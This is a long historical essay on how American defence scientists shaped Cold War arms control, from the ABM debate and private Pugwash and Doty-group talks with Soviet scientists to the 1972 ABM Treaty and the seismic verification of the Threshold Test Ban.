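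Under President Kennedy, the experts no longer had to persuade others to take their ideas into the government. Wiesner became science adviser, McGeorge Bundy of Harvard became national security adviser, and the economist Carl Kaysen joined Bundy's staff. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, hired analysts from RAND. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the field a permanent government staff.

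The experts' influence on the hotline between Washington and Moscow is fairly clear. Schelling was among several people who had suggested a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. This gave both leaders a reason to adopt the proposal, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a teleprinter line.

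They had less success with the size of the American arsenal. Wiesner and Kaysen argued for fewer land-based missiles than the Pentagon wanted. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because he thought Congress would not accept many fewer. Missiles in silos were harder to destroy than bombers on runways, but the idea of stability did not require 1,000 of them. The historian Francis Gavin questions Schelling's legacy in his essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). According to the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), he argues that political constraints drove the American nuclear posture. The Minuteman decision fits that view better than it fits a theory of expert influence.

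### The dispute over missile defence

In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be an interceptor for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The American armed forces wanted their own system. Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, had just argued in *Scientific American* that the arms race had no technical solution. Paul Nitze, an experienced defence official, called their article "outrageous, an incitement, an example of dirty pool", according to a history that Adler cites. He evidently thought insiders were using their authority in a political campaign.

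The most direct evidence of the experts' access is the account in York's memoir of a White House meeting in January 1967. President Johnson asked the past and present science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build it. They answered no to both questions. McNamara already agreed with them, and probably wanted the President to hear it from people with scientific authority.

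In a public speech in September 1967, McNamara explained that each side's preparations prompted the other to respond, which he called an action-reaction phenomenon. He also announced a smaller ABM system against China. Johnson faced an election the following year, and Republicans were ready to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. The experts had helped persuade McNamara and perhaps kept the system small, but they had not stopped it.

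The plan, named Sentinel, called for 15 sites in the continental United States, one in Hawaii and one in Alaska. Some were near large cities, where residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1968 Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin published a technical critique in *Scientific American*. Above the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround each warhead with decoys that radar may not be able to distinguish from it. Nuclear explosions in space could also blind the radar.

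President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. Adler explains that Safeguard used the same components but was meant to protect Minuteman silos and Washington, the centre of command. This made the theory of stability much harder to use against the system. Defending cities might encourage a country to strike first, but defending silos would help missiles survive to retaliate, which is what the theory recommends. Opponents could still argue that Safeguard would not work, or that the Soviet Union might take it for the start of a city defence.

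### The case for building it

Wohlstetter supported Safeguard because he feared that a Soviet attack could destroy American missiles on the ground, as he had earlier feared for bombers. He calculated that by the mid-1970s only about 50 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles might survive an attack, while George Rathjens of MIT put the figure at about 250. Both men wanted the missiles to survive, but they disagreed about how much blast a silo could withstand and whether the Soviet Union could fire replacements for missiles that failed. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely sided with Wohlstetter on the calculations, but did not judge whether the country should build Safeguard.

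Herman Kahn, another former RAND analyst, started from the possibility that deterrence would fail. The defence in the example above would make little difference against 1,000 warheads, but it could stop ten launched by accident, or an attack by a country with a small arsenal. Kahn thought a government should care whether it lost 20 million people or 100 million in a war. Teller also favoured defences, and doubted that anyone could safely predict the limits of a technology so early in its development.

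Another argument concerned America's promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe. The promise was less believable if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in reply, and allies who doubted it had a reason to build their own bombs. Horns of a Dilemma reports that Gavin sees the same tension between mutual vulnerability and American aims abroad. He also finds contradictions between Schelling's writings on arms control and those on coercion. This is a real difficulty, because Schelling wanted arms control to reduce the risk that a crisis would get out of hand, but he also explained how a government could use that risk to make its opponent back down.

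Kahn complained that the public debate was one-sided. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence opposed an ABM system. His estimate may have been too high, but many eminent witnesses opposed the system in the congressional hearings of 1969. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler quotes, praised these witnesses for separating the questions that science could answer from those that required subjective estimates. In his view, they discredited the simple idea that more arms meant more security.

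In August 1969 the Senate divided 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against the amendment, and it failed 51 to 50. The hearings suggest that experts made it easier for senators to oppose a president on a major weapon, but they cannot show that experts controlled the decision, since the scientists' side lost. The Vietnam War had also already made many senators suspicious of the Pentagon, and protests near the Sentinel sites had shown them that an ABM system could lose them votes. Without the war and the protests, the same testimony would probably have won over fewer senators.

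### A science without experiments

Adler points out that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they based their expectations of one partly on experts' theories and models. A seismologist who misjudged the strength of a signal could learn from the next explosion. Wohlstetter and Rathjens could test how accurate missiles were, but neither could observe how a frightened leader would act with 50 surviving missiles rather than 250.

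The long absence of nuclear war does not settle the matter either. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that Schelling's main insights depend on recognising the limits of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Field concludes that nuclear rivals would almost certainly have fought if they had behaved as game theory usually assumes. The absence of war is therefore evidence against a strict version of the theory. It is consistent with Schelling's looser version, but also with the view that leaders were horrified by nuclear weapons and would have avoided war even without advice on stability.

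Strategists could partly make their theory true, however. If both governments believe that neither will strike first, they can keep their forces calmer in a crisis, which gives each of them better grounds for the belief. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the tradition of not using nuclear weapons involved "somewhat self confirming expectations of non-use". Borden's theory could become true in the same way, because two governments that both expect to fight a nuclear war will prepare for one, and each will see the other's preparations as proof. The choice between rival groups of experts could therefore matter even though nobody could show which group was right. But belief cannot prevent every accident, since a radar may still give a false alarm when both governments are confident of peace.

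### Wilson's challenge to the arms controllers

Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that it is a myth that independent scientists restrained the military from inside, though Adler's history can give that impression. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he says the advisers represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, whose interests shaped the advisers' arguments about stability. They always called for more research and development to make better weapons, whatever else they recommended.

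Part of Wilson's evidence is that American strategists wanted to protect retaliatory weapons before they spoke of strategic stability, so they cannot have derived the policy from the theory. He regards stability as a metaphor from physics, economics and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), flexible enough to justify a wide range of policies. Skipped History, in *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War*, summarises his view by comparing stability to shrink wrap around weapons that the military and its contractors already wanted. The Safeguard debate supports his claim that the concept was flexible, since both sides could appeal to stability.

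He also traced the money through private letters, unclassified records and receipts. Matias (2026), in a review also titled *Strange Stability*, reports that the book describes a doctrine of "development without deployment", under which experts could oppose building a weapon while earning part of their living from research on it. Bethe and Garwin are the most striking example. According to Matias, they first submitted a draft that supported the weapon their famous article opposed, and the magazine's editors steered them towards the published version. Both had contracts with weapons makers at the time, which later scientists who took them as models of independence did not know.

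Reviewers have mostly taken up the financial argument. In its review of Wilson's *Strange Stability*, Publishers Weekly accepts that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in an endorsement printed with the book, describes liberal defence scientists as effectively co-opted by the system they set out to restrain. Matias, who studies technology policy and says he is no nuclear expert, sees a parallel in AI experts' ties to companies. He also cites Commander Michael Axel, who argues in a review for the U.S. Naval Institute that policymakers feel pressure to rely on experts' speculative forecasts because governments rarely use nuclear weapons. This is close to Haas's explanation of why uncertainty gives experts influence, and it would apply even if the experts had no contracts.

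The contracts show that many advisers were less independent than the public believed, and the advisers should have disclosed them. The contracts are weaker evidence of why a particular adviser held a particular view. Bethe changed his mind about muffled explosions in 1959, against his own political preference. A change between a draft and an article may have had several causes.

Adler has a reasonable answer to the argument about timing. A contractor or an air force general could want hardened silos without any theory of stability. The theory added the unwelcome claims that Soviet missiles should also be safe from attack and that American cities should stay undefended. Officers found those claims odd, and contractors stood to earn an enormous amount from a nationwide ABM system. McNamara adopted much of this reasoning after experts had developed it, which is better evidence of their influence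 than his support for submarines and silos. But he also had to consider the expense of a large ABM system, and an adviser who made his living from research would lose little by opposing deployment.

Wilson's criticism is stronger on disarmament. The arms controllers argued that nobody could verify complete disarmament, and that the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter between rivals with 1,000 each, but would give one country a monopoly if everyone else had none. Wilson replies that this argument was very convenient for the research organisations the advisers represented, which is true but does not make the argument wrong. By 1969 Schelling could dismiss the earlier talk of "general and complete disarmament" as fantasy and pretence, and few people with access to the President would have disagreed.

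Defence money had supported experts on both sides of the Safeguard debate, including those at Teller's laboratory and at RAND, where Wohlstetter and Kahn had made their names. This funding may well explain why so few on either side wanted weapons research to stop, though it alone can hardly explain why Teller, Wohlstetter and Kahn disagreed with Wiesner and York about deployment.

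## Private meetings between American and Soviet scientists and the ABM Treaty, 1957–1972

By August 1969, when the Senate voted on Safeguard, an American missile defence system, the Soviet Union had been building its own around Moscow for several years. American experts who thought such defences dangerous could lobby their own government, but limiting both countries' defences also required Soviet consent. Some of these experts had been making their case privately to Soviet scientists since 1964. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which left almost all of their cities undefended. Several scholars have given the private meetings part of the credit for the treaty.

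### Pugwash and Dartmouth

In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed in the last days of his life. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end human life, and urged scientists to meet and assess the danger. Two years later Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Three came from the Soviet Union. Later conferences kept the name Pugwash and drew scientists from the two superpowers, their allies and non-aligned countries.

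Participants were supposed to speak for themselves, not for their governments. The Americans could do so freely, but Soviet scientists needed permission to attend. The Soviet government hoped the conferences would promote its foreign policy, as other peace conferences it supported already did, and it monitored what its delegates said. The historian Fabian Lüscher argues that early Soviet members could lose their places if they openly contradicted their government, but that Western colleagues would stop taking them seriously if they only repeated its positions.

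When the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The scientists made acquaintances there whom they could later visit and write to, and this probably mattered more than any statement a conference issued. Pugwash (1964) claimed more in a newsletter, expressing "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each superpower keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. It pointed out that ideas discussed at Pugwash closely matched those at the official talks in Geneva, but we cannot tell from this who borrowed from whom.

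The Dartmouth conferences, named after the American college that hosted the first, began in 1960 by most accounts, though Adler gives 1959. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, started them and invited writers, business people and former officials as well as scholars. Participants discussed American-Soviet relations in general, so the conferences were a less likely place to work out how a missile interceptor affects deterrence.

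### Paul Doty's study group

Pugwash conferences lasted about a week and had to cover many countries' concerns, so some American scientists wanted longer talks with the Soviets alone. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide, *RG XXI-B*, the Academy began organising these talks in 1961. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, became chairman in 1963, and the Ford Foundation funded the work. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation. The members usually called their project the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, and others called it the Doty group.

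The first meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. It was off the record and dealt with international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and anti-missile systems. Full meetings were irregular after that. The guide lists a second one in Moscow on 29 March 1965, but the date is doubtful because the committee's files include a meeting on 25 April to prepare for Moscow. By December 1967 Doty was regretting three years without close contact. The group met in Moscow that month, and again in October 1969, September 1970 and July 1972.

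The two sides stayed in contact between their meetings. Millionshchikov visited Cambridge in February 1965, and three of the Americans spoke with him in April 1967. He and Doty exchanged cables throughout. Members also met at Pugwash conferences, and in 1969 they began their bilateral talks in Moscow the day after a Pugwash conference in Sochi ended.

A rule of confidentiality kept the talks out of the newspapers, but governments knew about them. *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), a secret American report now in the National Security Archive, describes Millionshchikov's October 1967 letter inviting the Americans to Moscow and his interest in "the ABM race in particular". On 5 December the scientists making the trip met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The United States had already proposed official talks and was waiting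 for an answer. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), written by one of those present and also in the National Security Archive, records that almost all the specialists on Russia thought the scientists could help most by drawing the Soviets into those talks.

The American minutes of the Moscow meeting, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, show how the participants handled this double role. Doty told his hosts that his group had good contacts in government and held views close to the administration's, but that its members were there as individuals and would distinguish, where necessary, between their own opinions, official policy and American public opinion. He also asked what agreements might become possible after the Vietnam War, and said the answer would be the most useful message his group could take home. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist in the group, described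 a memorandum he had written for people in Washington, who had told him they would be glad to have his views.

This meeting was more official than the term "Track 2" suggests. The American group included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, the Soviets at the table included Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the commission that ran Soviet weapons production. A first deputy defence minister, a general responsible for disarmament on the General Staff, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel sat in a back row behind him, where people came and went and never spoke.

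No Soviet scientist could safely have dissented with Soviet defence officials listening from the back row. When the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called the Vietnam War a great gulf between the two sides, Millionshchikov added that every Soviet participant agreed with him. The Americans disagreed among themselves more freely, though Kissinger spent much of the second day explaining official policy. One advantage of having the defence officials there was that they heard the American case against missile defence directly and did not depend on a scientist to repeat it later.

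### A paper on missile defence, 1964

Soviet officials heard the idea of limiting missile defences before Soviet scientists heard it at Pugwash. Nazarkin (2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch on 16 January 1964 with William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster argued that both countries could renounce large ABM systems, and said one would cost at least 15 to 20 billion dollars.

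Eleven days later a Pugwash conference opened in Udaipur, India. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles. They gave it to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, Gell-Mann recalled that most of the Soviet scientists were afraid to speak, but their leader, Millionshchikov, had the Communist Party's confidence and could talk. Over breakfast, Millionshchikov told the Americans that their paper was completely crazy. People in Moscow asked him how Soviet science would protect them from American missiles, and he would not tell them that it shouldn't try. He added that a government that adopted such a policy would not get a single vote at the next election, and the Americans tried not to laugh too loudly.

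Millionshchikov also objected to the paper's "exchange ratio arguments", which he associated with RAND. An exchange ratio compares the cost of a defence with the cost of overcoming it. If, for example, an interceptor costs three times as much as the warhead it can stop, an attacker can cancel every addition to the defence for a third of the price, and the defender has spent the money without becoming safer. This calculation may be correct, but it is hard to explain to somebody who wants protection, and a Soviet listener had another reason to distrust it because it came from the American side.

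Gell-Mann told this story in a 1997 interview in which he also dated a 1967 summit to 1965, so one should not rely on his exact wording. Better evidence that the two sides were far apart at Udaipur comes from December 1967, when the Soviet historian Vladimir Khvostov contrasted what the Americans had said there with what he was hearing in Moscow. Jerome Wiesner agreed that in 1964 his colleagues were only beginning to assess the effects of missile defence.

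The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reports in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after his change of mind found him noticeably more sympathetic later in 1964. They attributed this to the informal meetings in between, the longest of which was the fortnight in Cambridge that June. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* (Physics Today, 1989) that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, later helped persuade their government to accept limits on missile defence. Other Soviet participants were harder to convince. In October 1964 Nikolai Talensky, a retired general who attended Pugwash conferences, published an article defending anti-missile systems as purely protective.

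Soviet scientists could read the argument for limiting ABM systems in American journals, but it was framed there in terms of American interests. In conversation, Wiesner or Doty could explain why a limit would also serve the Soviet Union. Repeated meetings also helped the Soviets judge whether the Americans were sincere, since a government that wanted to keep its rival undefended might well send scientists to argue against missile defence. By 1967, the Soviets had evidence of their sincerity, having watched the same men argue in Washington against an ABM system for years. The time between meetings also allowed a Soviet scientist who had rejected the idea in front of colleagues to reconsider it without having to admit on the spot that he had been wrong.

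### From refusal to treaty

In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara urged him to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin refused, arguing that a weapon that protected people did no harm and that the two countries should limit offensive missiles instead. Millionshchikov had made a similar argument at Udaipur. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann recalls that the idea of limiting missile defences had by then caught on a little in both governments, and he blames the later delay on the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Kosygin's refusal, which Gell-Mann does not mention, suggests that the scientists had either not persuaded the premier or not reached him.

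McNamara had announced that September that the United States would build the Sentinel ABM system, so the Americans who arrived in Moscow in December could not easily ask for a ban. Doty conceded that both countries evidently meant to have light ABM systems, and argued that these would be harmless as long as they stayed light. Ruina said that Soviet statements about missile defence had made it hard for Americans to argue against it, since few politicians wanted to leave the United States without a system the Soviet Union might have.

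The Soviet agenda for the meeting included "ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin". This is the best contemporary evidence of a change in Soviet thinking, because Millionshchikov introduced the subject in front of defence officials only six months after Glassboro. Somebody in Moscow must have authorised a discussion of limits, but it is unclear from this evidence whether scientists had already persuaded the government or the government was using them to find out what the Americans would accept.

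The discussion suggests that some Soviet participants had learned the American theory without accepting all of it. Kapitsa asked why the Americans worried about mobile land missiles when they had long praised submarine missiles for being hard to attack. By the logic of strategic stability, both should be reassuring. George Rathjens answered that submarines were large enough for the other side to count while they were being built, whereas mobile missiles could be hidden. Shchukin, the best-placed Soviet weapons official at the table, rejected a central part of the American case, the claim that missile defence had led the United States to develop missiles with several warheads each. Rathjens insisted that it had.

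Khvostov and Millionshchikov welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which they regarded as a Soviet position that the Americans had finally adopted. The Americans did not entirely share this view, but Wiesner agreed that the two kinds of weapons had to be linked and proposed that the participants tell both governments so.

On 27 June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both kinds of weapon. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. By then Kissinger was national security adviser, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation.

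President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. These limits ruled out a nationwide system like Sentinel. Two years later the governments reduced the limit to one site each. A separate interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of offensive missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The preamble of the ABM Treaty follows the American experts' reasoning almost entirely, stating that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

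### The evidence for the scientists' influence

Evangelista, drawing on Russian archives and interviews with Soviet participants, presents the most thorough case that the scientists made a difference. Several Soviet members of Pugwash knew Brezhnev, Kosygin or members of the commission that handled arms control, or worked under people who did. One of their superiors, Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy, argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. The political leadership noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference.

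Evangelista also explains why a dictatorship might be open to such influence. In a conversation recorded in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Spencer, 1994), he said that civilians in the old Soviet system had great difficulty reaching the top leaders, but that the leaders could put an idea into effect if it caught on. In Washington, by contrast, opponents of the Safeguard missile defense system had plenty of access but failed to stop it.

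In the same conversation Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. His book describes many plausible ways the argument could have reached Brezhnev or Kosygin, but gives very little evidence that a scientist put it to them. The Soviet government made such decisions in secret, so the missing documents are only weak evidence against him. Still, his account lacks a dated memorandum or a named official who changed his mind after hearing from a scientist. Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of the book, judged the argument powerful, but he had helped to found one of the physicians' organisations that the book studies.

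The testimony of other scientists is mostly late and second-hand. Adler's sources on the spread of the idea include an essay by Doty, a memoir by Herbert York and von Hippel's article, all published more than twenty years after Udaipur by people who knew one another. In Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, von Hippel, who did not take part in the 1964 talks, describes a 1980s letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists recalled how American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet scientists that missile defence was futile and would provoke an arms race. This Soviet confirmation matters, but the committee wrote just after President Reagan had proposed a new missile defence. It was asking whether American scientists had changed their minds, and reminding them of their old argument was a good way to win their help.

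TIME's *Arms Control* reported that, before the talks began, Rathjens and his fellow adviser George Kistiakowsky argued that the two countries' basic assumptions about defence differed so much that they would have grave difficulty finding common ground. This suggests that Soviet experts had not yet accepted the American theory. Rathjens had attended the Moscow meeting and Kistiakowsky had long worked with Doty, so both should have been among the first to know of such a change.

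### Parity, technology, cost and structure

Another of the Soviet Union's reasons for changing its position between June 1967 and June 1968 was that it was catching up with the United States. Doty observed in Moscow that the United States had stopped adding missiles while the Soviet Union was rapidly building more. A limit on weapons would have frozen Soviet inferiority in 1964 but would confirm near equality by 1969. Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute that studied the United States and had attended the 1967 meeting, said publicly before SALT that the gap was no longer significant and that this made restraint easier.

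Another reason was the American ABM programme. When Kosygin refused a limit, only the Soviet Union was building a defence. By the following summer the United States had committed itself to Sentinel, and three days before Gromyko's announcement the Senate voted to keep funding it. Soviet leaders knew that American electronics were better than theirs, so even a leader who had never heard of strategic stability could see the advantage of stopping the American system, especially if he had begun to doubt that the Soviet one would work. This explanation, which gives some of the credit to a programme the scientists opposed, fits the timing at least as well as their own account.

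Evangelista replies that many people in Moscow were still optimistic about missile defence, so technical doubts alone can't explain why Soviet leaders gave it up. If he is right, something else must have persuaded them, and the argument about stability is a good candidate. If Soviet engineers had already concluded that defence was hopeless, the leaders gave up little and didn't need that argument to persuade them. The surviving evidence isn't enough to tell which was the case.

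Saving money probably made a treaty more attractive to Soviet leaders without determining when they accepted one. According to a U.S. State Department history, the CIA judged in two studies from early 1964 that Khrushchev wanted to economise on defence, but work on the Moscow system continued. Soviet leaders also had a diplomatic reason to negotiate, because they and the Americans were asking other countries to give up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the Moscow meeting, Kissinger warned that states without such weapons resented this demand while the superpowers continued their arms race. Nazarkin regards the superpowers' agreement to hold talks as a kind of recognition of their own duties under that treaty.

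The political scientist Steve Weber offered a broader alternative in 1990, which Adler discusses. In the usual structural theory of international politics, all states have the same functions and differ only in how much power they have. Weber argued that nuclear weapons had made the United States and the Soviet Union joint custodians of the international system, a function no other state had. Since either could destroy the system, both had to manage their rivalry so that it survived. On this view, their shared role would have pushed them towards cooperation regardless of who met at Udaipur.

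Weber's theory explains well why two enemies would want some rules, but it explains much less well why they restricted defences so severely, because a custodian might just as reasonably want a shield against accidents. It also doesn't easily explain the timing, since both countries could already destroy the international system in June 1967, when Kosygin refused to limit ABMs. Somebody still had to argue that an ABM system was a danger rather than a protection, and American scientists had done so since 1964. But American officials had made the same argument, from Foster's lunch with Dobrynin to McNamara's appeal at Glassboro, so the Soviet leaders would have heard it even without Pugwash.

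Scientists meeting privately probably made the argument for limiting missile defences more credible in Moscow. McNamara had an obvious interest in stopping a Soviet weapon, whereas Millionshchikov and Artsimovich could tell their leaders that the argument made sense from a Soviet point of view. This most likely made a strict limit easier for Soviet leaders to accept. They would probably have agreed to some limit anyway, because they were approaching nuclear parity with the United States and wanted to stop the American system.

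### Whose idea the treaty embodied

Adler describes the spread of American ideas in this case as hegemonic. American experts developed the theory at home, and their government chose it as the basis for negotiations with the Soviets. The term usefully corrects the impression that scientists from the two countries discovered a truth together. Soviet diplomats may have used the language of stability because their American counterparts expected it.

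This account leaves out some of what the Soviets contributed. They had insisted for years on treating offensive and defensive weapons together, and the 1972 agreements did so. Some also had their own reasons to worry about nuclear war. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, a Soviet physicist remembers that his teachers at the Kurchatov Institute, who had spent years working on the bomb, were already asking how to prevent its use. Millionshchikov had been the institute's deputy director.

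The American government also signed partly for reasons other than belief in the theory. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, senior officials under Nixon valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat. When the Reagan administration adopted a looser reading of the treaty in 1985, the Senate resisted. Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) explains that senators mainly wanted to stop presidents from reinterpreting treaties without their consent.

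Podvig also shows that Moscow's commitment to the treaty was less constant than Russian officials later claimed. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to discuss limited missile defences with the United States, the first time the Soviet Union had agreed to consider a system that would violate the treaty. In January 1992 President Yeltsin called the treaty important for strategic stability but, in the same speech, proposed building a global defence with the Americans. Russian arms manufacturers that had lost their state funding hoped for American contracts. Podvig attributes Russian enthusiasm mostly to a desire for partnership with Washington, although one could also defend Yeltsin's proposal in terms of the theory, since a shared defence against accidental launches need not threaten either partner's ability to retaliate. The enthusiasm faded by 1995 as relations cooled, and the United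 States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### A selected case

Historians study the ABM Treaty as an example of private diplomacy because it was the outcome the scientists wanted, so it is a poor guide to how often such diplomacy works. The same people, with the same access to their governments, also discussed many other issues. At the 1967 meeting in Moscow, they spent the second day on Vietnam. Kissinger explained in detail how a halt to American bombing might lead to negotiations, and several Americans asked the Soviets to help persuade Hanoi, but the war went on for more than seven years afterward.

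Evangelista's book covers more than missile defence. It also examines nuclear testing and conventional forces under Brezhnev, in the chapters "Nothing More to Talk About" and "A Train without a Locomotive". Neither subject had produced an agreement comparable to the ABM Treaty by 1972. Soviet scientists were no less eminent or well connected when they turned from missile defence to testing, so the difference probably lay in what Soviet leaders were prepared to give up. By 1972, those leaders had several reasons to give up a missile defence that did not work very well.

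## Joint measurement and the verification of a test ban, 1974–1996

In July 1974, two years after the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1976 treaty applied the same limit to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The US Senate had approved neither treaty by the late 1980s, but both governments said they would respect the limit.

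In 1958 the experts had argued over whether seismographs could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to recognise, so the later dispute was about how large the explosions were. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. By then American seismologists had set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, as guests of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

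### Why the same explosion looks bigger in Kazakhstan

To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists measure the size of a particular wave on a seismogram and correct it for distance and for conditions at the recording station. This gives the seismic magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the yield. They then need a formula to convert the magnitude into kilotons, which they can derive only from explosions of known yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that the United States had declassified the yields of enough tests to establish a formula for its Nevada test site. The Soviet government kept most of its yields secret.

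The Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet yields. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, and it absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave. The Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, in which *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

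- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

If seismographs recorded a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula would give log *Y* = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.69, which is a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula would give log *Y* = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or 2.2, which is about 160 kilotons. An official who relied on the Nevada formula would accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit more than threefold, even though the Semipalatinsk formula puts the test close to the limit. American analysts knew that the sites differed and corrected for it, so the dispute was about how large the correction should be.

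The same geology had probably misled American experts a generation earlier. In 1960 the Soviet delegation in Geneva reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced seismic waves as strong as those a five-kiloton explosion would produce under the conditions of Rainier, the first contained American test. Albert Latter refused to accept this without more details. Khalturin and colleagues find the report understandable now that seismologists know how much the two countries' rock differs.

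Even with the right formula, an estimate of 160 kilotons doesn't prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the usual uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. Most seismologists thought better methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5. If a country tested repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half the estimates would exceed it. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the treaty. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. One of the first came from the Livermore weapons laboratory, whose founders had opposed a test ban and which had no obvious reason to be lenient.

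Random errors would have done little to hide cheating, because they largely cancel out over many tests. An uncertainty of a factor of two for one test shrinks to about 1.25 for the average of ten, so ten tests at 225 kilotons would have stood out. But a wrong correction for geology pushes every estimate in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove that error. The remedy was calibration. Foreign experts would measure a few explosions at the test site by an independent method and compare the results with the seismic records.

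*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the case for the administration's suspicions. It called any correction for geology an educated guess. It also argued that analysts could compare tests in the same area very accurately, because all of them suffer the same distortion, and that most of the tests that seemed too large came from one area, Shagan River. Comparing tests within one area was a sensible way to avoid correcting for geology, but the rock varied even within Shagan River. Ringdal (1989) compared seismic records with yields that Soviet scientists had just published, and found that two explosions in different parts of the area differed by 0.13 magnitude units after he allowed for their yields. By the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference is enough to make one explosion look about 50 percent larger than another of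 equal yield. The largest underground explosion at Shagan River, at an estimated 193 kilotons, also turned out to date from July 1973, before the treaty.

### American seismometers near the Soviet test site

The first joint measurements came from a private agreement. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC scientist, had the idea for the project and worked on it with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy. Within weeks Cochran's colleagues from the University of California had installed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan. These formed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

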